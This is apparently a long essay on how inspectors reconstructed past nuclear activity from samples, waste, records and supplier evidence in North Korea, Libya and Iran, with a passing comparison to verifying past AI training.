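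The inspectors also compared the plutonium with the declared history of the fuel. This history is usually measured by burn-up, the heat each tonne of fuel has produced, in megawatt-days. Albright calculates that plutonium like that in the samples came from fuel with a burn-up of roughly 300 to 330, which was more than North Korea's account allowed. Higher burn-up means more plutonium in each rod. The published figures suggest the same discrepancy, though they are rounded and come from different sources. If 86 rods weighing 6.24 kg each contained 130 grams of plutonium altogether, their burn-up was only about 270.

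### What North Korea's answers could explain

North Korea offered two main explanations. The first was that waste from the 1975 experiments had mixed with the newer waste, which would account for the different isotopes. The second was that the IAEA had misjudged the burn-up by assuming that the reactor irradiated its fuel more evenly than it did. According to an IAEA official whom Albright cites, the North Koreans said that the control rod pattern had depressed the reaction on one side of the core during the early years.

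Both explanations are physically possible. Even in normal operation, fuel near the centre of such a reactor can reach several times the burn-up of fuel near the edge, so a calculation that assumes the wrong burn-up pattern could easily give the wrong result. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought a few of the inconsistencies would disappear if one accepted North Korea's description of how the reactor had run. But North Korea supplied few operating records to support that description, whereas South Africa had just given inspectors fifteen years of logbooks to check a similar kind of claim.

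Neither explanation could account for the glove-box results. The reactor's unevenness does not affect how fast plutonium-241 decays. The 1975 experiments were done in another building, more than ten years before construction of the Radiochemical Laboratory began. Even if some of that old plutonium had reached the glove boxes, it would have contained more americium-241 than plutonium-241 by 1992. Mixing a little of it with plutonium from 1990 could make the mixture appear to date from 1989, but not from 1991, because adding older material can only raise the apparent age.

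North Korea could therefore plausibly explain the evidence that depended on waste and reactor calculations, but it had no good explanation for the dates obtained from the dust. Those dates were enough to show that its declaration of a single campaign was almost certainly false.

### Grams or kilograms

The samples were not enough to show how much plutonium was missing, because a dust particle from a campaign that produced five grams may be identical to one from a campaign that produced five kilograms.

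IAEA inspectors considered two possibilities. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it had declared, which by Albright's account would have added at most a few tens of grams. Or it might have removed many more rods from the 5-megawatt reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) therefore refers to possible additional plutonium of "grams or kilograms". Some later accounts go further than what the agency told its member states at the time. *Nuclear archaeology*, for example, says the agency concluded that the undeclared plutonium amounted to kilograms.

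The estimates in kilograms relied heavily on intelligence. American officials said that the reactor had shut down in 1989, for 100 days according to the defence secretary, Les Aspin, or for about 70 according to a later official. Analysts had pieced together a rough history of the reactor's power from satellite images of steam over its cooling tower. The calculation then went:

plutonium in removed fuel = tonnes of fuel removed × kilograms of plutonium per tonne

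The isotopes in the samples implied 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne of fuel. The amount of fuel removed was mostly guesswork. Albright estimates that one refuelling machine could have unloaded about half of the 50-tonne core in 70 days, while May and colleagues think two machines could have emptied it. Between 25 and 50 tonnes of fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, or 6 to 13 kg after processing losses, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. If the operators had used the shutdown only to repair the reactor and remove damaged rods, the same calculation would give about 0.13 kg.

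US intelligence agencies judged that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or possibly two bombs, though Lewis notes that the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Albright took the large estimates seriously but warned that they might be too high, because nobody in government wanted to have underestimated North Korea's plutonium.

### The two waste sites

Waste could help show whether North Korea had reprocessed more fuel than it declared. The declared campaign had used 86 irradiated rods, and North Korea said it had also run 172 fresh ones through the plant as a test. Together these contained about 1.6 tonnes of uranium. Secretly reprocessing a whole core would have left some 50 tonnes of uranium, along with highly radioactive fission products, all of which would be much harder to hide than a few kilograms of plutonium.

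US satellite photographs drew attention to two sites. One was an outdoor waste store for the research reactor, with a distinctive pattern of round and square holes that the Soviet Union had used elsewhere, including in Iraq. May and colleagues write that North Korea covered it with earth in August 1992 and planted trees to hide the road to it. Some of the trees died within months, and workers planted more. North Korea showed inspectors another store nearby and said it had been in use since 1977, but that store had not existed until the middle of 1992.

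The other place was a building east of the Radiochemical Laboratory, which analysts called Building 500. Early photographs showed two storeys, and trenches that seemed to be for pipes from the laboratory. In later photographs, earth piled against the walls had turned the lower storey into a basement. Inspectors had been inside in September 1992. They saw a one-storey building under military control, and their hosts said it was a workshop for military vehicles and had no basement. The inspectors had no equipment to check for one. Albright puts this visit before the IAEA received the satellite intelligence, while May and colleagues write that the inspectors went there at the suggestion of the United States. Perhaps the inspectors had a tip but had not yet seen the photographs.

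The IAEA asked to return and take samples from below the floor. North Korea refused, although it had earlier invited IAEA officials to visit any site, declared or not. It objected that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. In a March 1993 statement, the government called this intelligence a fabrication by the United States, with which it was still technically at war, and predicted that opening one military site would lead to demands for another.

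The worry had some basis, because a hostile government could try to use inspectors as scouts, and the IAEA had no satellites of its own to check the photographs with. The agency replied that its doubts about the initial report had begun with its own samples and North Korea's figures, so it could not ignore what it had received about the two sites. The agency's argument seems stronger, because inspectors could have tested the intelligence themselves by visiting with a drill and a radiation detector. Blix also offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets, as long as they did not prevent sampling.

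On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites, and asked for historical records and information about waste. The Board of Governors looked at the satellite photographs later that month and gave North Korea one month to comply. North Korea answered on 12 March by announcing that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported the matter to the UN Security Council.

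The IAEA's Board based its finding on North Korea's refusal of access and information. It also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium, and the samples alone could not have shown that it had hidden a significant amount. To act on the inconsistencies, the Board only had to show that North Korea was preventing the IAEA from resolving them.

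The inspectors still did not get into the basement. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, shortly before it would have taken effect, and then let them inspect only enough to maintain the seals and cameras at its declared plants.

### Unloading the reactor in 1994

The fuel in the reactor offered another way to check the declaration. North Korea maintained that nearly all of it was the original load from 1986. If the country had secretly replaced much of it in 1989, many of the rods would be about five years old instead of eight.

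The core had 812 vertical channels, each holding a stack of up to ten rods. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions as they came out and measure their burn-up. It needed the positions because rods can reach the same burn-up over different lengths of time. A rod with a burn-up of 400 might have spent eight years in a position that added 50 a year, or five years in a position that added 80. Inspectors who did not know where the rod had sat could not tell which was true, and would learn very little from the measurement. The total for the whole core would not help much either, since North Korea had never provided a reliable record of how hard the reactor had run.

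North Korea shut the reactor down in April 1994 and began unloading it in May without the measures the IAEA had asked for. It let inspectors watch the rest of the unloading but would not let them select fuel rods. At talks in Pyongyang from 25 to 27 May, it offered to let them take samples later from the cooling pond. The inspectors rejected the offer because the rods' original positions in the reactor would be unknown by then, which the agency said would make the measurements "meaningless".

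They had expected more time for the argument. North Korea had told the IAEA that unloading would take two months, and several officials thought it would take much longer. But the operators had a new, faster machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and by one official's account they worked around the clock. By 27 May the operators had removed almost half the fuel. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed, and by the middle of the month nearly all of them were in the pond.

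Inspectors could still count all 8,000 or so rods. The unloading had destroyed only the information about where each had been in the reactor. Physical evidence often depends on this kind of context, so an agreement that preserves objects but not their positions and dates may leave inspectors with very little. Some tests remained possible. May and colleagues suggest combining neutron measurements of the rods with the reactor's logbooks and measurements of its internal structure. Samples of the reactor's graphite might also still reveal how much plutonium it had made in total.

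The hurried unloading doesn't prove that North Korea had a bomb. North Korea behaved like a state with something to hide, but it was also bargaining with the United States, and uncertainty about its past was one of its few assets. It might have scattered the rods even if it had no bomb and only wanted others to think it did.

### Postponing the past

On 10 June the IAEA's Board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea, which responded by leaving the agency. The United States was seeking sanctions at the Security Council. Former president Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang. The talks that followed led to the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994.

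North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and the Radiochemical Laboratory, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern power reactors, of a type less suited to making weapons material. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. But North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a "significant portion" of the new reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear components. Inspectors would have to wait until then to demand access to the waste sites and try to verify the initial report of 1992.

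Three of the American officials involved later explained, in a book that Lewis quotes, that the president and his advisers had decided that stopping further production was more urgent than establishing what had happened before. The quantities of plutonium support that decision. The dispute about the past concerned perhaps 10 kg at most. The fuel that had just come out of the reactor contained about 25 kg, by Albright's estimate, and a larger reactor under construction at Yongbyon could have made 40 kg or more every year. Insisting on access to the waste sites first might have meant losing the freeze over a much smaller quantity.

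According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea after 1994, at first mainly about preserving evidence, and made no progress on the key issues. In September 2000 it estimated that verifying the initial report would take three to four years. The first key reactor components were due in mid-2005, so the work had to begin by mid-2002, but North Korea had not even agreed to discuss it.

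May and colleagues also considered how good an answer inspectors could expect if North Korea cooperated. In their example, the waste implies 8 kg of separated plutonium, but North Korea admits to 6 kg in a corrected declaration and presents it to inspectors. Even with open facilities and interviews with workers, inspectors might never explain the remaining 2 kg. They suggest that an uncertainty of about 25 percent is a realistic goal, and that the IAEA might accept such a gap from a fully cooperating state but not from one that still seemed to be concealing something.

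The Agreed Framework collapsed before the question came up. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the countries funding the reactor project stopped their shipments of fuel oil. In December North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It then announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, argues that the Agreed Framework should not be the model for a new freeze, because it did not specifically address undeclared enrichment or reprocessing plants and gave inspectors almost no authority away from Yongbyon. That fault is separate from postponing the investigation of the past, since negotiators could have left the events of 1989 until later and still allowed inspectors to look for new plants elsewhere.

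### The records of 2008

North Korea said that it reprocessed the 8,000 stored rods in the first half of 2003, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006. In 2007 it agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea to shut Yongbyon down again and declare its nuclear programmes. *North Korea’s Plutonium Declaration* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2008) describes a first declaration of about 30 kg of separated plutonium. The formal declaration of June 2008 reportedly gave 37 kg (Congressional Research Service, *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons*, 2013). North Korea also claimed to have used only 2 kg in its test, which Albright told Global Security Newswire was the most puzzling part of the declaration.

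North Korea still denied that it had reprocessed any significant amount before 2003, but this time it supported the denial with thousands of pages of operating records. American officials said an initial review of the records had found no evidence of covert plutonium extraction before 1992. Albright, whose 1994 article had set out the case for suspicion, now said the records were consistent with each other and with North Korea's statements, and that forging them would have been "tremendously difficult".

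These records deserve some weight, but less than South Africa's. The South African operators had written their logs before they had any reason to deceive inspectors, and the inspectors could compare the logs with the plant, the tails and the waste. North Korea had defended the same story since 1992, so it had sixteen years to make its papers consistent. Lewis, writing as the records became public, notes that they did not explain the many anomalies in the samples, the long shutdown in 1989 or the camouflaged waste site.

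One account fits both the records and the samples. North Korea may have left most of the first core in place, as it claimed, but run several small separations between 1989 and 1991 and declared only one. It would then have lied about the number of separations but told the truth about having less than a bomb's worth of plutonium. The concealed waste sites are evidence against this account, since burying a waste store and hiding the road to it is a lot of effort to conceal a few grams. But a government that had already made a false declaration might have hidden the evidence whatever the quantity.

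Weighing the plutonium might not have settled this. Lewis roughly estimated that North Korea would have separated 30 to 50 kg in total if the early campaign was small, and 40 to 60 kg if it was large. These ranges overlap, so even an accurate total of 45 kg would have fit either case.

Sampling might have settled the question, but North Korea would not accept it. In October 2008 American officials announced a verification agreement, but it was only verbal, and North Korea then said it had not agreed to sampling at its nuclear sites. Talks in December failed to produce a written agreement. North Korea was willing to hand over documents it had selected, but not to allow the kind of sampling that had contradicted its declaration in 1992. In April 2009 it expelled the monitors again.

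### What could still be learned

The question appears to remain open in 2026. The IAEA updated its fact sheet in 2018 and kept the conclusion that it had never been able to verify the initial report.

If inspectors did gain access, the waste would probably be the best place to begin. *Nuclear archaeology* notes that the IAEA measured only a few isotopes in the 1990s, which limited what it could reconstruct. The paper also describes a simulated mixture of waste from two campaigns, one declared and one hidden. The concentrations of five isotopes were enough to recover the age and burn-up of both campaigns and the proportions of the mixture. The simulation was simplified, with a known reactor design and measurement errors of 5 percent, and real tanks at Yongbyon may hold waste from many more campaigns. But the material lasts well. Caesium-137, one of the five isotopes, has a half-life of about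 30 years, so more than two-fifths of what the plant produced in 1990 should still exist.

The americium clock is less useful for dating this plutonium now. In 1992, the ratio was twice as high in plutonium separated two years earlier (0.10) as in plutonium separated one year earlier (0.05). By 2026, a one-year difference in plutonium from that period changes the ratio by only about 6 percent. Later reprocessing campaigns have also used the same plant. The 1992 inspectors could distinguish three successive years partly because they arrived so soon afterwards.

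The disputed quantity matters less than it once did. The 8 or 9 kg of plutonium that North Korea may have separated before 1992 would have been its whole arsenal at the time. *Nuclear archaeology* cites a 2021 interview in which the American physicist Siegfried Hecker put the country's stock at 25 to 48 kg of plutonium and 600 to 950 kg of HEU, so the disputed amount is now smaller than the uncertainty in the plutonium estimate.

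## Libya: suppliers, shipments and interviews

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it had been pursuing a secret nuclear programme and would give it up. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement had been in force since July 1980, but the IAEA had known of little there beyond a Soviet-built research centre at Tajura, near Tripoli, and a stock of uranium concentrate.

In October 2003, before the announcement, the Italian coast guard acted on American intelligence and diverted the freighter BBC China to the port of Taranto. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, officials there unloaded five containers of parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The sender was a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had used stolen designs to enrich uranium for Pakistan's first bomb.

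Libya had bought a nuclear programme but produced almost nothing with it. Its scientists had irradiated a few dozen small uranium samples and separated a little plutonium from two of them, but by Libya's account they had never enriched any uranium. Inspectors could learn very little from a material balance, unlike in South Africa and North Korea, which had each run a production plant whose expected output could be estimated. They had to find out what Libya had ordered, how much of it had arrived and whether any of it was still hidden. Sellers also hold evidence of a purchase, which the buyer cannot easily destroy, so records of chip sales and smuggling could matter for reconstructing past AI training.

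### What Libya said it had bought

On 29 December 2003 Libya gave the IAEA a four-page "time line" of undeclared work going back more than twenty years, and agreed to act as if it already had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), a report to the Board the following May, lists twelve locations connected with the programme, including two centrifuge sites, a machine shop and a uranium store at Sabha.

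Centrifuge enrichment starts with uranium concentrate (yellowcake). A conversion plant turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, and centrifuges spin this gas at very high speed to separate the isotopes. Libya had plenty of concentrate, very little hexafluoride and no working centrifuge plant.

The concentrate was the easiest part to check. Libya said it had imported 2,263 tonnes between 1978 and 1981, and the two foreign producers supplied documents that confirmed the total. In July 2004, after Libyan workers had spent months rearranging the store, inspectors counted 6,367 drums, exactly the declared number. They tested 160 random drums with instruments and weighed and sampled another 23, according to the IAEA's August report, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). If one drum in a hundred had been fake, the 160 tests would have had about an 80 percent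 chance of catching at least one. Such an inventory stays useful for a long time. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says 2.5 tons of uranium has gone missing* (2023) reports the loss of about a thousandth of the imported concentrate, which inspectors could hardly have noticed without a good count. Local forces soon claimed to have recovered it.

The hexafluoride was more worrying. Libya had received two small cylinders from the Khan network in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001, about 2 tonnes in total, and had declared none of it. One small cylinder contained depleted uranium and the other two cylinders contained natural uranium. Two tonnes of natural hexafluoride contain less than 10 kg of uranium-235, well below a significant quantity. But the original agreement was for 20 tonnes, which would contain about 96 kg. With typical losses to the tails, a working plant might have turned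 that into HEU containing roughly 55 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities. It was therefore important to know whether the other 18 tonnes had arrived.

Libya could not make up the difference itself. In the 1980s it had bought a conversion plant in modules from a Japanese company, but the plant came without instructions and could not make uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors took wipe samples from its surfaces and found no evidence that it had ever processed uranium.

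The centrifuges came in two designs, an older one called L-1 and a more advanced one called L-2. Libya received 20 complete L-1 machines in 1997 and most of the parts for another 200. It began assembling small groups of them, but finished none. It then ordered 5,000 L-2 machines and the supporting equipment, and later raised the order to 10,000 machines. Large quantities of L-2 parts began arriving in December 2002, but without any rotating parts. A centrifuge works by spinning a rotor, a thin-walled tube that is very hard to make. Without rotors, Libya could not use the thousands of casings and fittings it had received.

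### Questioning the sellers

Libya let the inspectors go wherever they asked and usually gave clear answers, but often it could not produce documents. It blamed repeated reorganisations of the government bodies in charge. The inspectors therefore had to look abroad. They compared Libya's account with payment and shipping papers, questioned members of the network, and made inquiries in the countries where the network had obtained its goods. The agency eventually named thirteen such countries, including Malaysia, Turkey, Switzerland and South Africa. The work was slow, partly because some of the people involved were facing legal action.

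Pakistan had pardoned Khan, the most useful witness, and when the Los Angeles Times investigated in late 2004, it would not let the IAEA or the United States interview him. His associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, who had managed the dealings with Libya, gave Malaysian police a long account of the network but left out its South African branch. Such witnesses have reasons to protect themselves and their friends, so their failure to mention something is weak evidence that it didn't exist. Their testimony is much more useful when they volunteer something that the buyer has concealed.

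Inspectors' samples contained particles of low-enriched uranium and HEU from centrifuge parts and the floor of the L-1 test area. Either Libya had used enriched uranium after all, or the equipment was already contaminated when it arrived, as Libya said. Libya's explanation was plausible, because at least one L-1 casing had been in service in the supplier country until 1987. Most of the particles also resembled material from that country in their content of uranium-236, an isotope almost absent from natural uranium.

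To confirm this, the IAEA needed samples from the supplier. At first the supplier country took its own samples and sent the agency the data. The IAEA replied in August 2004 that it couldn't finish the investigation without taking independent samples. In May 2005 Pakistan sent it centrifuge components to test, and the results supported Libya's explanation. Pakistan still chose what to send, but it had little reason to incriminate itself to help Libya.

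Some sellers remained unknown. The IAEA compared impurities in the hexafluoride with samples in historical databases and found no match, although it traced the cylinders' route. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, a news report from 2004, quotes an agency official who had "uncorroborated information" that North Korea might have supplied nuclear material. It also mentions a Malaysian police account that the hexafluoride came from Pakistan. Kelley, one of the two weapons inspectors in Libya, later said flatly that North Korea had produced a cylinder of it from Pakistani uranium. But the IAEA still could not confirm the origin in 2008, which left a gap because inspectors cannot ask an unidentified supplier what else it sold.

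### What Libya had left out

The sellers' evidence showed that Libya's time line was incomplete. Libya had said that it decided to revive the programme in 1995 and received the first centrifuges in 1997. In early 2007, members of the supply network told the IAEA that their contacts with Libya had begun long before 1995.

When the inspectors asked about this, Libya gave them a fuller history. Khan had met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell centrifuge technology, but Libya decided the project was beyond its abilities. Further meetings between 1989 and 1991 led to a deal. Libya received some L-1 drawings and components in January 1991, and a UN embargo the next year stopped the rest. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists had seen the stored goods and received some of them, which gave the inspectors unusual corroboration of Libya's account.

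Former employees of another middleman revealed that Libya had also not disclosed its efforts in the 1980s to obtain designs for facilities that could handle reactor fuel, including a reprocessing plant able to recover about 10 kg of plutonium a year. In December 2006 Libya let the IAEA examine two boxes of microfiches. The inspectors identified some of the engineering companies involved and interviewed engineers who had worked on the designs in 1986. The engineers had known that the job was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. The microfiches left out the most sensitive parts of the plants, and the numbering of the boxes suggested that more boxes might be missing. Libya said it had received nothing more.

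Crail argues in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions mattered only for the history and did not point to an attempt to keep a weapons capability. That seems right, since the deals were old and most had come to nothing. The same person had run the programme since 1995, so Libya may simply have reported the history as its current managers knew it. But in August 2004 the IAEA had judged that Libya's declarations appeared consistent with the information it had verified, and it might never have learned of the omissions if the network's members had kept quiet.

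### Evidence shipped to the United States

Between late January and early March 2004, while inspectors were still investigating the programme, the United States removed the centrifuges, their parts, related sensitive equipment, the uranium hexafluoride and the conversion plant from Libya. The IAEA sealed several of the items, and all the centrifuge equipment remained available for later examination.

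Moving the equipment to the United States was much better than destroying the evidence, as South Africa had done with its weapons records. The agency later fully analyzed the equipment there to test whether Libya's declarations were complete and to trace the network. The move separated the parts from their surroundings, much as North Korea's unloading had done with its fuel rods, but inspectors had already recorded some of the context. In January they had found the L-2 parts in unopened boxes, which supported Libya's claim that it had never assembled or tested them.

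Libya had handed over drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive, which it said the network had supplied in late 2001 or early 2002. Western intelligence had not known that Libya had them. By Kelley's account, the IAEA's director general at first wanted them destroyed in Libya under verification, but then recognised their value as legal evidence. The agency had no secure place to keep bomb designs, so the documents went to the United States under IAEA seal and remained the agency's property. Before the transfer, the two weapons inspectors had one day to read the documents, and used them to work out which machines and materials Libya would have needed.

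Because the design documents had survived, specialists could examine the paper to work out when the documents were printed. Warrick and Slevin (2004) reported in *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* that investigators had traced the designs to China by way of Pakistan.

Custody of the papers did not rule out the existence of other sets. Libya insisted that it had never had any other weapon documents and had received none in electronic form. The IAEA called it "practically impossible" to prove or disprove this. The agency later learned that the network stored much of its sensitive information, including weapon designs, as computer files.

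### Orders that never arrived

A list of purchases can also help identify purchased goods that are missing. In March 2004, a container of L-2 parts reached Libya after officials overlooked it on the BBC China. Libya reported its arrival, which is some evidence of good faith because nobody else seems to have noticed that the container was missing.

A specialised lathe for making centrifuge parts, which American investigators found in Libya, led to a much larger consignment. Import and export records showed that the lathe had spent about a year at a factory near Johannesburg. South African police raided the factory on 1 September 2004 and found eleven shipping containers packed with pipes, pumps and valves for an enrichment plant of 1,000 centrifuges. A middleman told police he had urged the owner to melt everything down and burn the drawings, but the owner had kept it all. This was probably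 the supporting equipment that Libyan engineers had told the IAEA they had inspected in another African country, although the IAEA understood that set to be for 10,000 centrifuges.

The rotors are harder to account for. A US official told the Arms Control Association that components Libya had ordered but not received had three possible explanations: the suppliers had cheated Libya, the goods had gone back to the sender, or a third party had them. The Week's *The case of the missing nukes* summarises a later newspaper report that equipment meant for Libya, including centrifuges, had gone to an unknown buyer. Perhaps nobody had made most of the rotors. The South African factory was supposed to produce rotors for the 1,000 centrifuges, but its owner's lawyer said it had given up because the special steel was unavailable in the country.

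Inspectors in Libya only needed to establish that the rotors had not arrived. But if the rotors existed, they were now a problem in some other country, and an agency that investigates one state at a time could easily lose track of them.

### "Consistent" and "not inconsistent"

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the report that closed the special investigation, used two grades for Libya's statements. A statement was "consistent" if it agreed with itself, with the agency's findings and with all other available information. It was "not inconsistent" if nothing credible contradicted it but there was too little information to confirm it, for example because the events were many years old. The agency said it had less confidence in the second kind.

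| Libya's statement | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| It ordered L-2 centrifuges but received no rotating parts | Equipment, particle samples, interviews, payment and shipping papers | Consistent |
| The enriched uranium particles came in on foreign equipment | Components and information from Pakistan, further samples | Consistent |
| It never acquired the means to make hexafluoride | Equipment, manufacturers, a middleman's former employee, foreign officials | Consistent |
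| It had no working centrifuge before 1992 | A few documents, old parts, samples, interviews | Not inconsistent |
| The network delivered only about 2 tonnes of hexafluoride | Interviews with Libyans and network members | Not inconsistent |
| It did no work on the weapon documents | Site visits, interviews, an assessment of Libyan industry | Not inconsistent |

Inspectors generally gave Libya's statements the higher grade when they had objects or papers to compare with what people told them, and the lower grade when they relied mostly on memories or on a search that found nothing. For the claim about hexafluoride, for example, they had weighed and analysed what arrived but had only interviews to show that nothing else did.

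The agency chose "not inconsistent" for the programme as a whole. It admitted that it had "not been able to reconstruct fully" some parts, because the work had been secret for two decades and few documents supported Libya's account. Reporting two grades was useful because readers could not have told from a single verdict that the evidence about the centrifuge order was much better than the evidence about the hexafluoride.

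### Closing the case on a cooperative state

The IAEA told its Board in September 2008 that the issues it had raised were no longer outstanding, and it went back to routine inspection. It had not yet concluded that Libya had no undeclared material or activities, but said it would keep working towards that conclusion. Kelley reports that it had drawn this broader conclusion by 2018.

Closing the investigation was probably reasonable. To make HEU, Libya would have needed rotors, a supply of hexafluoride and a plant to connect the machines, and it had lost its supplier for all of them. Much of the evidence for this came from foreign companies, police and smugglers, whom Libya did not control. Even if Libya had kept a copy of the bomb design, it lacked the nuclear material for a bomb.

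The search for weapons work relied much more on Libya's cooperation. Two inspectors did it in about 30 person-days. They and their Libyan hosts chose the sites together, so there were no surprise visits, and no member state briefed them on the programme. They noticed that every site they were offered was within about 100 km of Tripoli. Kelley had heard rumours of North Koreans at al-Kufrah, in the far south-east, but the team did not treat the rumours as a serious concern. A search like this could show that the declared institutes were harmless, but it was unlikely to find a workshop that Libya wanted to hide.

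Accounts of Libya's cooperation also differ. Kelley writes that it stopped quickly once the United States and Britain had lifted sanctions, and that Libya refused to provide financial and political documents, probably to protect officials from evidence of corruption. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it had unrestricted access and that Libya had supplied detailed information about its payments to the network. Libya may have released the payment records after Kelley's visits. It kept answering questions until 2008, but it added the most important information after someone else had told the inspectors what to ask about.

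### The chemical weapons found in 2011

Libya also declared its chemical weapons at almost the same time, and later events tested those declarations more severely than the nuclear ones. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 2004 and declared its stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the treaty. IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures* lists the main items as 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent, 1,390 tonnes of precursor chemicals and 3,563 empty aerial bombs. Libya declared no loaded munitions.

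In November 2011, after rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi, the new government announced that it had found more chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (Westcott, 2014) lists 517 artillery shells, eight 250 kg bombs loaded with mustard and 45 plastic tubes of the agent. The hidden mustard totaled about 1.6 tonnes, or 6 percent of the new total. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) confirms that the original declaration had not mentioned these munitions.

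Gaddafi's government had therefore declared most of its mustard agent and kept back the part that was ready to use. OPCW inspectors had been in the country regularly since 2004, but only to check declared stocks and watch their destruction. The treaty does allow "challenge inspections" of undeclared sites, but IDSA notes that no state had ever used one.

The same government made its nuclear declarations in the same weeks and with the same promise of openness, so its cooperation deserves less weight than it seemed to in 2008. The chemical find doesn't show that Libya also hid nuclear equipment, because the centrifuge programme depended on foreign suppliers who could and did contradict Libya. Libya had its own chemical weapons plants, so fewer outsiders could probably have revealed an omission there. The find casts more doubt on the nuclear claims that relied mainly on Libya's word, above all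 the claim that it had kept no copy of the bomb design.

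## Iran: rebuilding a baseline after monitoring was interrupted

South Africa, North Korea and Libya each had to account for years before inspectors arrived. In Iran, the gap came after the IAEA already had a good record of the centrifuge programme. For five years from January 2016, inspectors could follow Iran's centrifuges from the workshop to the enrichment hall. Iran cut off most of that information in February 2021, and by September 2025 the agency had concluded that it could never recover what it had missed.

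The IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record, from seals, cameras and inspections, of what happened to monitored items. Suppose inspectors count 500 centrifuge rotors in a storeroom, seal the door and point a camera at it. If they return three months later to an intact seal and a recording of a closed door, they know the 500 rotors are still inside and don't need to count them again. If the seal and the camera have both failed, they have to recount, and the new count won't show what passed through the room in the meantime.

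### What the 2015 deal added

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974, but the agreement covers nuclear material, which new centrifuges don't contain. Under that agreement alone, inspectors can measure the uranium at declared plants but have no routine way to learn how many centrifuges Iran has built. They also learn little about uranium concentrate, because most safeguards procedures begin at a later stage of processing.

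The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) largely filled these gaps. Iran agreed to it in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It began declaring how many rotor tubes and bellows (the flexible joints that connect the tubes in longer rotors) it made and held. Cameras covered the workshops that made these parts, the testing of finished machines, the stores of spare centrifuges and the production of uranium concentrate. An instrument at Natanz, the main enrichment site, continuously measured how enriched the uranium was, and inspectors could visit Natanz and a second plant at Fordow daily on request. A flow meter recorded the output of heavy water, which is needed in certain reactors suited to making plutonium. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which it never ratified.

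To equip a secret enrichment plant with centrifuges while the cameras were running, Iran would have had to make the parts somewhere else or be filmed removing them.

### Recordings that inspectors could not watch

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments one at a time. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law to suspend some inspections unless the United States lifted its sanctions, as the security news site HSToday reported. Iran then notified the IAEA that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures", including the Additional Protocol, on 23 February 2021.

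Most of the measures could fairly be called "voluntary" because they went beyond the safeguards agreement. But the word did not fit the rule that Iran must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. According to the agency, this rule is part of arrangements under the safeguards agreement that Iran cannot change alone.

Two days before the deadline, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reached a temporary understanding in Tehran. The IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation announced that the agency would continue its "necessary" monitoring for up to three months, and they later extended the arrangement. The two organisations did not publish the annex listing the monitoring activities, according to the Arms Control Association. The cameras and instruments kept running, inspectors serviced them every three months, and the recordings stayed in Iran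 under seal. The IAEA could not view the recordings, but it hoped to use them to reconstruct the missing period if Iran returned to the deal.

Under this arrangement, if someone had carried rotors out of a workshop in April 2021, the camera might have recorded it, but inspectors would have found out only when Iran released the recording. The arrangement also depended on the equipment surviving. In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj, where Iran made centrifuge parts, damaged some of the cameras and destroyed data, according to the IAEA (2022). The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) dates the resulting gap from June 2021 to January 2022, and estimates that the agency would have about a year and a half of video to review if Iran ever handed over all the recordings.

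The understanding ended in June 2022. The IAEA's Board censured Iran on 8 June, and Iran retaliated by having the monitoring equipment disconnected. In a letter to the IAEA, Iran described the devices as "beyond" its safeguards commitments. Between 9 and 11 June, inspectors removed 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and the heavy water flow meter, and stored them under seal at the same sites. According to the Arms Control Association, Grossi warned that within three to four weeks the gap would be a "fatal blow" to reviving the deal.

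### From "considerable challenges" to "not possible"

The IAEA's assessment worsened over the next three years. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2022) set out what a reconstruction would require. Iran would have to supply all its records, and the agency would have to test them with extra inspections and establish that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all this went well, "considerable challenges" would remain in confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water.

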